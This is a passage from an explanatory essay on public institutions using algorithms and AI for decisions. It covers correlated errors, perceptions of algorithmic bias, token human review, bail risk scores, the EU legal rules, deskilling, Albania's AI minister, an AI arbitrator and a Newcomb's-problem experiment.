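When one official makes a mistake, another often won't repeat it. If a claimant can ask for a fresh decision and two officials err independently, the chance that both get her case wrong is 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%. But an algorithm that processes the same file again will probably make the same mistake, so the chance that both of its decisions are wrong stays close to 8%, or 40% if she belongs to the group.

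The same thing happens when many institutions use one model. A candidate rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but if five employers screen applications with the same model, all five may reject her because it misreads one feature of her CV. None of the employers would see anything odd, because each rejects her only once.

Real officials do not err independently, since they may share a prejudice or follow the same bad instructions. A language model's answers can also vary between runs or when the wording changes. The difference between officials and a model is therefore smaller than the arithmetic suggests, but a fault in a widely used model still affects cases across the whole system, much as Robodebt's averaging did.

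Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers train these models on overlapping web text and use similar designs and methods for refining their behaviour. But Dover and Lerman found that models often disagreed when judging individual people. A second model could therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but an agency can't assume it will catch the most important ones.

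### Whether people notice biased algorithms

Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model when they saw its mistakes, but bias is harder to see than a wrong forecast. A claimant knows only her own result, so she can't tell whether the algorithm treats her group worse. Even if she saw other people's results, she might not recognise a difference as bias.

*Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced racial or gender disparities when an algorithm, rather than a human, had made it. Members of stigmatised groups reacted the same way. People believed that algorithms, unlike humans, apply the same rules to everyone. This belief also made them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes and more willing to accept the stereotypes behind them.

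People who think an algorithm treats everyone identically may explain an unequal result by supposing that the groups really differ, so their belief in its impartiality could survive evidence against it. For example, they would suspect the motives of a manager who hired few women, but might take the same result from a program as evidence about the applicants.

People also react less strongly to discrimination they know about when an algorithm is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. Participants, who in one study were technology workers, were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible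 or find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

This reaction is partly reasonable, because a program feels no malice. But the company chose the program, and the women who lost the jobs are no better off because it lacked malice. The reaction also creates a perverse incentive, since a company could reduce the blame it faces for discrimination by having an algorithm make the decisions. It would give up some credit too, because people praised a company less when an algorithm, rather than its employees, had reduced gender inequality.

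People can be less outraged by a biased algorithm and still consider it unfair. Participants in Lima's experiments, for example, rated the discriminatory program poorly. But someone can also consider an automated refusal unfair because nobody listened, without suspecting discrimination or being angry with a particular person. A low fairness rating therefore does not guarantee that the public will notice when an algorithm's mistakes fall mostly on one group.

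### How little public testing there is

If claimants can't see a pattern of mistakes, someone else has to look for it. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation (a British charity that funds social research), mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Only seven had a public evaluation, while 37 had none and one was still being evaluated. Of the 27 tools already in regular use, 22 had no public evaluation, so the lack of evaluations was not just because the tools were new.

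Few of these tools actually judge cases. Most help professionals with tasks such as transcribing hearings, searching documents and scheduling cases, and those for the public mainly give legal information or help people complete forms. Some organisations may also have tested their tools without publishing the results. The review suggests that people who trust or distrust these tools have little information to base their opinion on, but it doesn't show that British courts are letting untested tools decide cases.

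Some of the published evaluations were not independent. Government bodies carried out three evaluations of government tools, academics carried out three, and a vendor commissioned one. Across the wider research, Sargeant found that evaluators tended to measure time saved and staff satisfaction. No study examined what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system, or measured whether effects differed between groups.

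Publishing existing data would not be enough for better testing, because legal records rarely contain an independently correct answer. A model that agrees with past rulings may only have learned the courts' mistakes. To complete a table like the one for the 10,000 claimants, an agency would need to have experts decide a large sample of cases again, without knowing what the official or the algorithm had decided, and then compare the mistakes group by group.

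## What a human reviewer adds, in appearance and in fact

An agency can respond to doubts about an algorithm by adopting a hybrid procedure, in which an official has the final say. People find this much fairer than a decision by an algorithm alone, even when the official checks very little.

### How little review it takes to seem fair

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. People rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Algorithms that decided alone scored lower than humans, as Chen and colleagues had found in 2022, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation. According to NJB's seminar summary of the project, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers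 also varied how thorough the review was, and even a brief review closed the gap.

Review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to the seminar summary, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, so review may have had less to close. One guess is that a judge's involvement is less reassuring to people who distrust judges. A court that looked only at average ratings would miss the difference.

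Chen and colleagues warn that these results make human-washing possible, where human review that changes little is used to make an algorithmic decision look legitimate. People give brief and thorough reviews about the same fairness rating, but a thorough review takes more of an official's time. A court that cares mainly about its reputation therefore has little reason to require thorough review, even if the algorithm is badly flawed.

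An earlier experiment found that people do give some credit for thoroughness. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about three decisions: where to send police patrols, whom a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
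|---|---|---|
| Official analyses every case and also sees the algorithm's assessment | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses a case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The thorough hybrid did best, partly because people expected two assessments to be more accurate than one. But the light review closed 0.20 of the 0.25-point gap between the algorithm and the official, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Participants read that the official usually relied on the algorithm alone, so they did not think somebody checked every case.

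Beliefs about accuracy did not explain why the fully automated procedure scored lowest, although they had explained more than a quarter of the gap in the 2022 court experiments. The two studies covered different decisions, and the 2023 participants came from an online labour marketplace and were mostly men, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Participants' preferences were much the same whether they imagined the procedure applying to themselves or to the public.

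Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated hybrid legal decisions about as fair as human ones and AI decisions as less fair. The study had only 264 participants, so it is weak evidence that hybrid and human decisions are seen as equally fair. If the three groups were equal in size, it had about a 40% chance of missing a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

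### Whether reviewers trust the machine too much

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking that would have revealed its errors. A referee shows it if she signs a draft that cites the wrong law, although she would have found the right one had she written the ruling herself. To measure it, researchers need cases that the machine got wrong and a comparison with officials who worked without it:

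automation bias = share of the machine's errors that officials accept − share of the same cases that officials get wrong unaided

Suppose a program makes wrong recommendations in 100 cases. Officials who see these recommendations follow 70 of them, while officials who decide the same cases alone get 30 wrong. The program's advice has then caused 40 extra mistakes. The rate at which officials agree with the program does not measure this effect, because they might have reached many of the same decisions without it.

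Officials can also make the opposite mistake, following an algorithm's advice when it fits their own view and dismissing it when it doesn't. The algorithm then changes few decisions but gives officials something to cite in support of what they already wanted to do.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) describes the best test so far, an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether judges at bail hearings saw the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources and tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

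Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time. But across 1,891 cases, seeing it did not significantly change how often they released people who reoffended or were strict with people who did not reoffend. That held across gender and race. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In another, algorithmic advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

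Results from observational studies look more favourable. A meta-analysis of 22 of them found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants had been jailed before a tool was adopted, that reduction would lower the share to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways, and in a before-and-after comparison, the effects of those efforts would be attributed to the tool.

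Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign so far of judges relying on them too much. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but the evidence comes almost entirely from American judges using simple scores. A judge who sees a score still has to work out a decision, whereas Nevada's language model drafts a complete ruling, with reasons, for the referee. She may find it harder to notice what the draft omits than to disagree with a number. Research on automation bias in other fields also suggests that workload matters, and states adopt such tools partly because their referees have too many cases.

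### Why judges follow a score in one case and ignore it in another

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes the version the state introduced in March 2011, which had 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the category but not the total.

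In June 2011 the state legislature began recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but just before the change judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

The change let Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges now received a recommendation of leniency for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, while the scoring stayed the same. They became more lenient just below this cutoff. The new law also required judges to consider the score, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this requirement, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff.

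Judges also became more lenient in cases where the score told them nothing new. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors at all, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, people can see the judge's mistake, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A simplified version of the argument is that a judge sets money bail when:

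chance of misconduct × blame for releasing the person > cost of detaining the person

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of misconduct is 0.2, the blame for it is 10 and the cost of detention is 1.5. The expected blame is 0.2 times 10, or 2, which is more than the cost of detention, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature's recommendation takes a third of the blame off her, the expected blame falls to about 1.3 and she releases the defendant, although her opinion of him has not changed.

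This may also explain a result from Virginia. The state introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that a low score may have given political protection to judges who wanted to be lenient.

Virginia's score for non-violent offenders was instead meant to keep low-risk people out of jail. In a working paper published in final form as *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and below the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall incarceration did not fall, there was no robust evidence that reoffending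 did, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Judges departed from the score most clearly when the offender was young. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The researchers estimated how the score affected young defendants compared with older ones, and what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

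| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges used the score | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Many of these judges apparently knew that a young man was likely to reoffend but thought he deserved a second chance, so not every departure from the score was an error. But judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. They were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

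In an earlier version of the Kentucky bail study, Albright (2024) similarly found that recommendations of leniency helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. A uniform rule can therefore widen a racial gap if some judges follow it more than others.

Judges quoted in TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) also treated scores differently depending on the charge. They often deferred to the score when they thought a charge reflected poverty or addiction, since a mistake would do little harm to their reputations. They were more sceptical in cases of rape or domestic violence, because the stakes were higher and they thought the score underrated the risk from violent partners without long criminal records. The second concern is a good reason to override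 a score, because it is about a specific weakness in how the score works.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. The judges soon went back to their usual practice after the vote, so they probably had not learned to trust the algorithm.

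Officials with less independence may respond more strongly to recommendations. Albright cites a study of the US immigration service in which the release rate halved after its software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of those recommendations may not explain the whole fall. The organisation around a judge can also encourage resistance, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a reoffending score.

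Even when judges follow recommendations, the practical effect can be small. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. Yet a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. These findings can both be true, because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have posted it and gone home.

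### When a review makes decisions worse

A reviewer can disagree with an algorithm without reducing its errors. The invented benefits algorithm from earlier makes 800 errors in 10,000 cases. If a reviewer reads every file, catches 10% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions, she corrects 80 errors but introduces 92 (1% of 9,200), so the total rises to 812.

The agency could truthfully announce that a human had reviewed all 10,000 decisions and changed 172 of them. That sounds like a working safeguard, but claimants would have been slightly better off without it. A review reduces the number of errors only if:

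share of errors caught ÷ share of correct decisions overturned > correct decisions ÷ errors

Here the right side is 9,200 ÷ 800, or 11.5, and the reviewer's ratio is only 10. If the algorithm made 400 errors instead of 800, she would need a ratio of 24. So a reviewer has to be more discriminating when the algorithm is more accurate, because almost everything she might overturn is correct.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
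|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Catches 10%, overturns 1% of correct decisions | 80 | 92 | 812 |
| Catches 50%, overturns 5% of correct decisions | 400 | 460 | 860 |
| Catches 50%, overturns 1% of correct decisions | 400 | 92 | 492 |

The third reviewer finds half of the algorithm's errors but does the most damage. An agency that judged reviewers by how often they intervened or how many errors they found would rate her highly.

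Even the weak reviewer in the second row could help if the agency sent her the cases its algorithm often gets wrong. In this example, 200 of the 800 errors fall among the 500 claimants with irregular earnings. If she reviews only those 500, she corrects 20 errors and wrongly overturns 3 of the 300 correct decisions, so the total falls to 783. She does more good by reading this twentieth of the files than by reading all of them, but the agency must first know which kinds of cases its algorithm handles badly.

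Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. Both groups added information from the file, but only the more successful judges picked out facts that mattered. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, reports simulations suggesting that workers and an algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone. Notes from the workers' discussions indicate that the algorithm led them to concentrate on information it lacked.

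Agencies might also help reviewers by warning them about an algorithm's biases. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. Participants granted or denied parole to imaginary candidates in three ways: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers made up the recommendations and charts, and the advice was right only half the time.

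Participants agreed with this useless advice 59% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. With the chart, agreement was 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout. The study's main finding was that each participant's accuracy differed less between male and female candidates, and between Black and white candidates, when the chart was present.

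That finding is doubtful, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Someone who judges only four men and four women will often be more accurate with one group just by luck. The last column shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| How participants decided | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
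| Alone (8 decisions) | 24 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice (16) | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and chart (32) | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The gaps shrank about as much as they would have if nobody had been biased to begin with. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but the pattern is so close to chance that the experiment needs repeating with equal numbers. Participants also found the system with the chart the hardest to use, and they correctly identified the group the AI's bias disadvantaged only 60% of the time.

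### What the law requires of a reviewer

European law relies heavily on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

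The word "solely" could make human-washing easy, because a person's signature might be enough to take a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance that the review must be more than a token gesture and must be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The reviewer who raised the errors from 800 to 812 would probably still satisfy these rules, because she read every file, had the power to change the result and used it 172 times.

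The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that help courts apply the law, assess eligibility for benefits or select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

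Some courts have restricted what algorithms may do instead of relying on human review. In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for the state's district courts bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases. Approved tools may help with other work, under human supervision. The ban removes the danger that a judge will approve a bad recommendation, but also any benefit from a good one, and it is hard to enforce against a judge who privately consults a chatbot.

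Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because everyone can assume that a human will catch the mistakes. The policies also shift responsibility to front-line officials, who did not choose the algorithm and may not be able to correct it. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

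Evidence that judges often ignore risk scores does not rebut Green's criticism, because a judge who overrides a score for poor reasons is no better a safeguard than one who always accepts it. The judges who outperformed their algorithm are better evidence against him, since they show that some people can review its scores effectively. An agency could test its own reviewers by including cases with known errors and recording how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

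Some people defend a right to a human decision for reasons other than reducing errors. The philosopher John Tasioulas has argued that something of value may be lost when a machine passes sentence, even a correct one, because a machine cannot take responsibility for it as one person to another. A human official can also answer an objection or show mercy when a rule fits a case badly. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave full automation a low rating that their beliefs about accuracy did not explain, which suggests that part of the public feels something similar.

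In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people would often be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than by a right to a human one. If an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may take little comfort in the official being human. Huq's position is easier to reconcile with support for a right to a human decision when mistakes are simple to correct than when someone's liberty is at stake.

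A right to a human decision would also require more than current review duties do. An official who starts from the program's draft and looks for faults has not clearly made the decision herself. To do so, she would have to analyse each case, as in the procedure that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought fairest, and that would take up much of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

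## How preferences can lead institutions to hand over authority too early or too widely

Light human review saves time, so a busy agency has a reason to settle for it. Choices like this could add up to handing over authority too early or too widely, even if nobody involved wants machines in charge. The table shows one way this could happen and the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence | Kind |
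|---|---|---|
| People who distrust officials find a machine attractive | Reminders of inequality made some people more willing to choose a hospital algorithm, but welfare claimants still leaned towards officials | Experiments and surveys, mixed |
| Leaders gain speed, savings or cover from blame | Institutions forecast savings, and experiments disagree about blame | Forecasts and experiments, mixed |
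| Human review makes the system acceptable | Even a brief review closed the average fairness gap in imaginary court cases | Experiments |
| Fewer people appeal | Explanations reduced people's intention to appeal against an imaginary ruling | Experiment, intentions only |
| Staff lose the skill to decide unaided | Doctors who had got used to AI found fewer growths without it | Observational study, from medicine |
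| Going back becomes costly | Little direct evidence | Mostly conjecture |

Nobody has followed an institution through all six steps. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% is invented, but the calculation is a reason not to treat the sequence as a forecast.

Institutions can hand authority to machines without the public asking for it. Nevada turned to AI to speed up appeals, though some of its lawmakers were sceptical, and Australia's government built Robodebt to recover money. Public opinion probably matters more often because it lets leaders do what they already had reasons to do than because it prompts them to act.

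### Who takes the blame

Leaders may want cover from blame but seldom admit it, so researchers have looked for the effect in experiments. In a 2022 laboratory study, *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that people who delegated a task escaped punishment for a harmful result more easily when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to another person.

Machines can also make it easier to do something wrong. For a 2025 paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie, more than 80% cheated to some degree. But these people were earning small sums for themselves, so the result may not apply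 to an official with a reputation to protect.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy studied how people blame judges in particular in a 2024 paper, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, agreeing with an algorithm did not reduce the blame judges received for a bad decision, and overruling one did not increase it. People treated the algorithm much like any other source of advice.

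The public's actual reaction matters, but officials act on the reaction they expect. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency, and Albright attributed this to their feeling protected from blame. They could have felt that way even if voters would have blamed them.

### Fewer appeals, weaker skills and a costly way back

Appeals correct mistakes only when the people who suffered them appeal and win:

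share of mistakes corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose the hypothetical benefits algorithm from earlier makes 800 mistakes, 20% of the people affected appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 96 mistakes, or 12%. If a reassuring explanation lowers the appeal rate to 15%, they correct only 72. The agency would see appeals fall and might conclude that its decisions had improved.

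In real disputes, by contrast, experts connect the spread of AI with an increase in challenges to arbitration awards, according to Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026). Unlike most benefit claimants, however, companies in arbitration have lawyers and large sums at stake.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel (Budzyń et al., 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Before the clinics introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, doctors at the same clinics found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall, because the researchers did not assign the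 AI at random.

Some skills seem to last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble with mental work such as keeping track of the plane's position. By analogy, a referee who signs drafts all day might remember the rules but get out of practice at working out which facts matter, though this is a guess that hasn't been tested on referees.

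New staff may never learn to decide cases themselves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues let some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students use GPT-4 while practising maths. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse when everybody later took an exam unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. An agency could try something similar by having trainees decide each case before they see the AI's draft.

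Even if nobody's skill declines, an agency may no longer have enough people to work without a program. For example, an agency whose 40 referees each decide 250 appeals a year, or 10,000 in total, might buy one and keep only ten referees to sign its drafts. If a court then bans the program, those ten can decide only 2,500 appeals in the following year, and the other 7,500 people have to wait while the agency recruits and trains replacements. A manager who suspects the program makes mistakes has to weigh them against that backlog, so she may leave it running despite evidence that would have made her stop it in the first month.

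### Albania's incorruptible minister

Albania is the clearest case of a government offering a machine as the answer to distrust. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI called Diella ("sun") would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services from private companies. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that Diella was to award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption". According to the Tirana Times, Rama presented it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

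The appointment was mostly symbolic. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* points out that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. The presidential decree made Rama formally responsible for Diella.

Rama later scaled back his promise. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he still expected a very high percentage of the work to proceed without human intervention, but said that a human commission would make the final decision and that anyone could check each step by hand. He had promised that AI would power 95% of the process by 2026, according to Tirfax News, but by July 2026 he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026).

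Diella may not be the system that eventually handles tenders, since Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understands that the state will buy a different one. Brojka also considers the claim that AI will reduce corruption to be unsubstantiated. The 2024 amendments that allow AI in procurement do not name the institution that would be liable if the AI went wrong. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favour companies that had won through hidden corruption, which would repeat the corruption and make it look legitimate.

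In practice, Diella helps people use the government's online services. In November 2026 the government released a video in which Diella's avatar presented a reform of centralised purchasing. According to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), the achievements listed in the video were more than 3 million interactions and help with issuing over 160,000 documents. Those figures suggest heavy use of these services, but they have no bearing on whether an AI can pick an honest bidder.

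Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that developed Diella. In December 2025 they placed its director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a group that manipulated tenders, the Tirana Times (2025) reported. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that prosecutors suspect kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that more than €40 million in assets was subject to seizure. As of August 2026 prosecutors had charged both officials but indicted nobody. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

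If the allegations are true, they expose a gap in Rama's argument. Although nobody can bribe a program, someone can bribe the people who buy it, choose its data or set its criteria. A citizen who prefers the machine because she distrusts officials still depends on officials to make those decisions. Albania promised to delegate tenders before it had any evidence, but it has not yet carried out that promise.

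### An AI arbitrator that both sides must choose

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need only documents and no witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The parties first confirm that the AI has summarised their submissions correctly. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator revises as needed and signs.

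The parties never see the AI's draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, so they cannot tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the award or changed nothing. This makes human-washing hard to rule out. The association could reduce that doubt by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result.

Forecasts from the association's early tests suggested that disputes would end 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. By March 2026, however, the AI arbitrator had not produced any awards, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

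Requiring both parties to consent greatly limits how many disputes go to the AI. If each party had an even chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, only a quarter of eligible disputes would go to it. A party that hopes for a sympathetic human can refuse the AI even if the other party prefers it. Claimants in Nevada have no such choice, so we can infer little from the arbitrator's slow start about how quickly an agency could impose a similar system.

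The association may still expand faster than the evidence justifies. Before the launch, AAA-ICDR planned to add more industries, kinds of dispute and higher-value claims during 2026. It also offers a simulator that predicts an outcome from one side's documents, which it hopes will ease scepticism. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the association and a legal research company, professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it, but in either case their trust isn't evidence that AI makes correct awards.

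### A judge whom nobody can sue

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered what happens if a judge leaves a decision entirely to AI. A man named Phillips sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had let AI decide his case without any human judgement. Judges are normally immune from civil lawsuits over their rulings, but Phillips argued that a ruling made this way was not the act of a judge.

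Federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected the argument in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that immunity depends on the kind of act, and ruling in a pending case is part of a judge's normal job. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law allows it.

The case therefore documents a rule about blame rather than an actual handover of authority. Immunity protects judges even when they act out of malice, so the court gave AI no special privilege. But litigants who cannot sue have to rely on appeals and on the bodies that discipline judges, and both work only if someone notices the problem.

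It may be hard to notice when a judge or arbitrator has handed a decision over to AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, so the result of such a handover can be overturned. But the article also raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance without glaring signs such as invented cases. A well-written AI ruling looks the same whether the judge signed it unread or checked every line.

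### Giving up money because an AI has made a prediction

Individuals as well as institutions treat AI as an authority. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their decisions because they think an AI has predicted what they will do. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, using an adapted version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice.

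Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted "only B" and nothing if it had predicted "both". The choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

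For comparison, some participants were told that a random device had filled Box B. The third study replaced the boxes with imaginary situations that had the same structure, such as a job interview, and compared predictions by AI with predictions by a human expert and with no prediction.

| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
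| 2, without interaction (601 people in all of Study 2) | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| 2, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3 (303 people, imaginary situations) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The figures are the shares who gave up the guaranteed reward. Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. (Odds compare the people who gave it up with those who took it, so this does not mean 3.39 times as many people.)

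Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI groups earned 10.7–42.9% less than people who always take both boxes. The range is wide because a lost dollar is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full, and all the money available when it is empty. Some participants gave up the dollar even when the device was random, so AI accounts for only part of the loss.

Giving up the dollar is not necessarily irrational. Some philosophers think that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. On this reasoning, someone who takes only Box B expects 3*p* dollars, and someone who takes both expects *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Taking only Box B is then better when:

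3p > 4 − 3p, or p > 2/3

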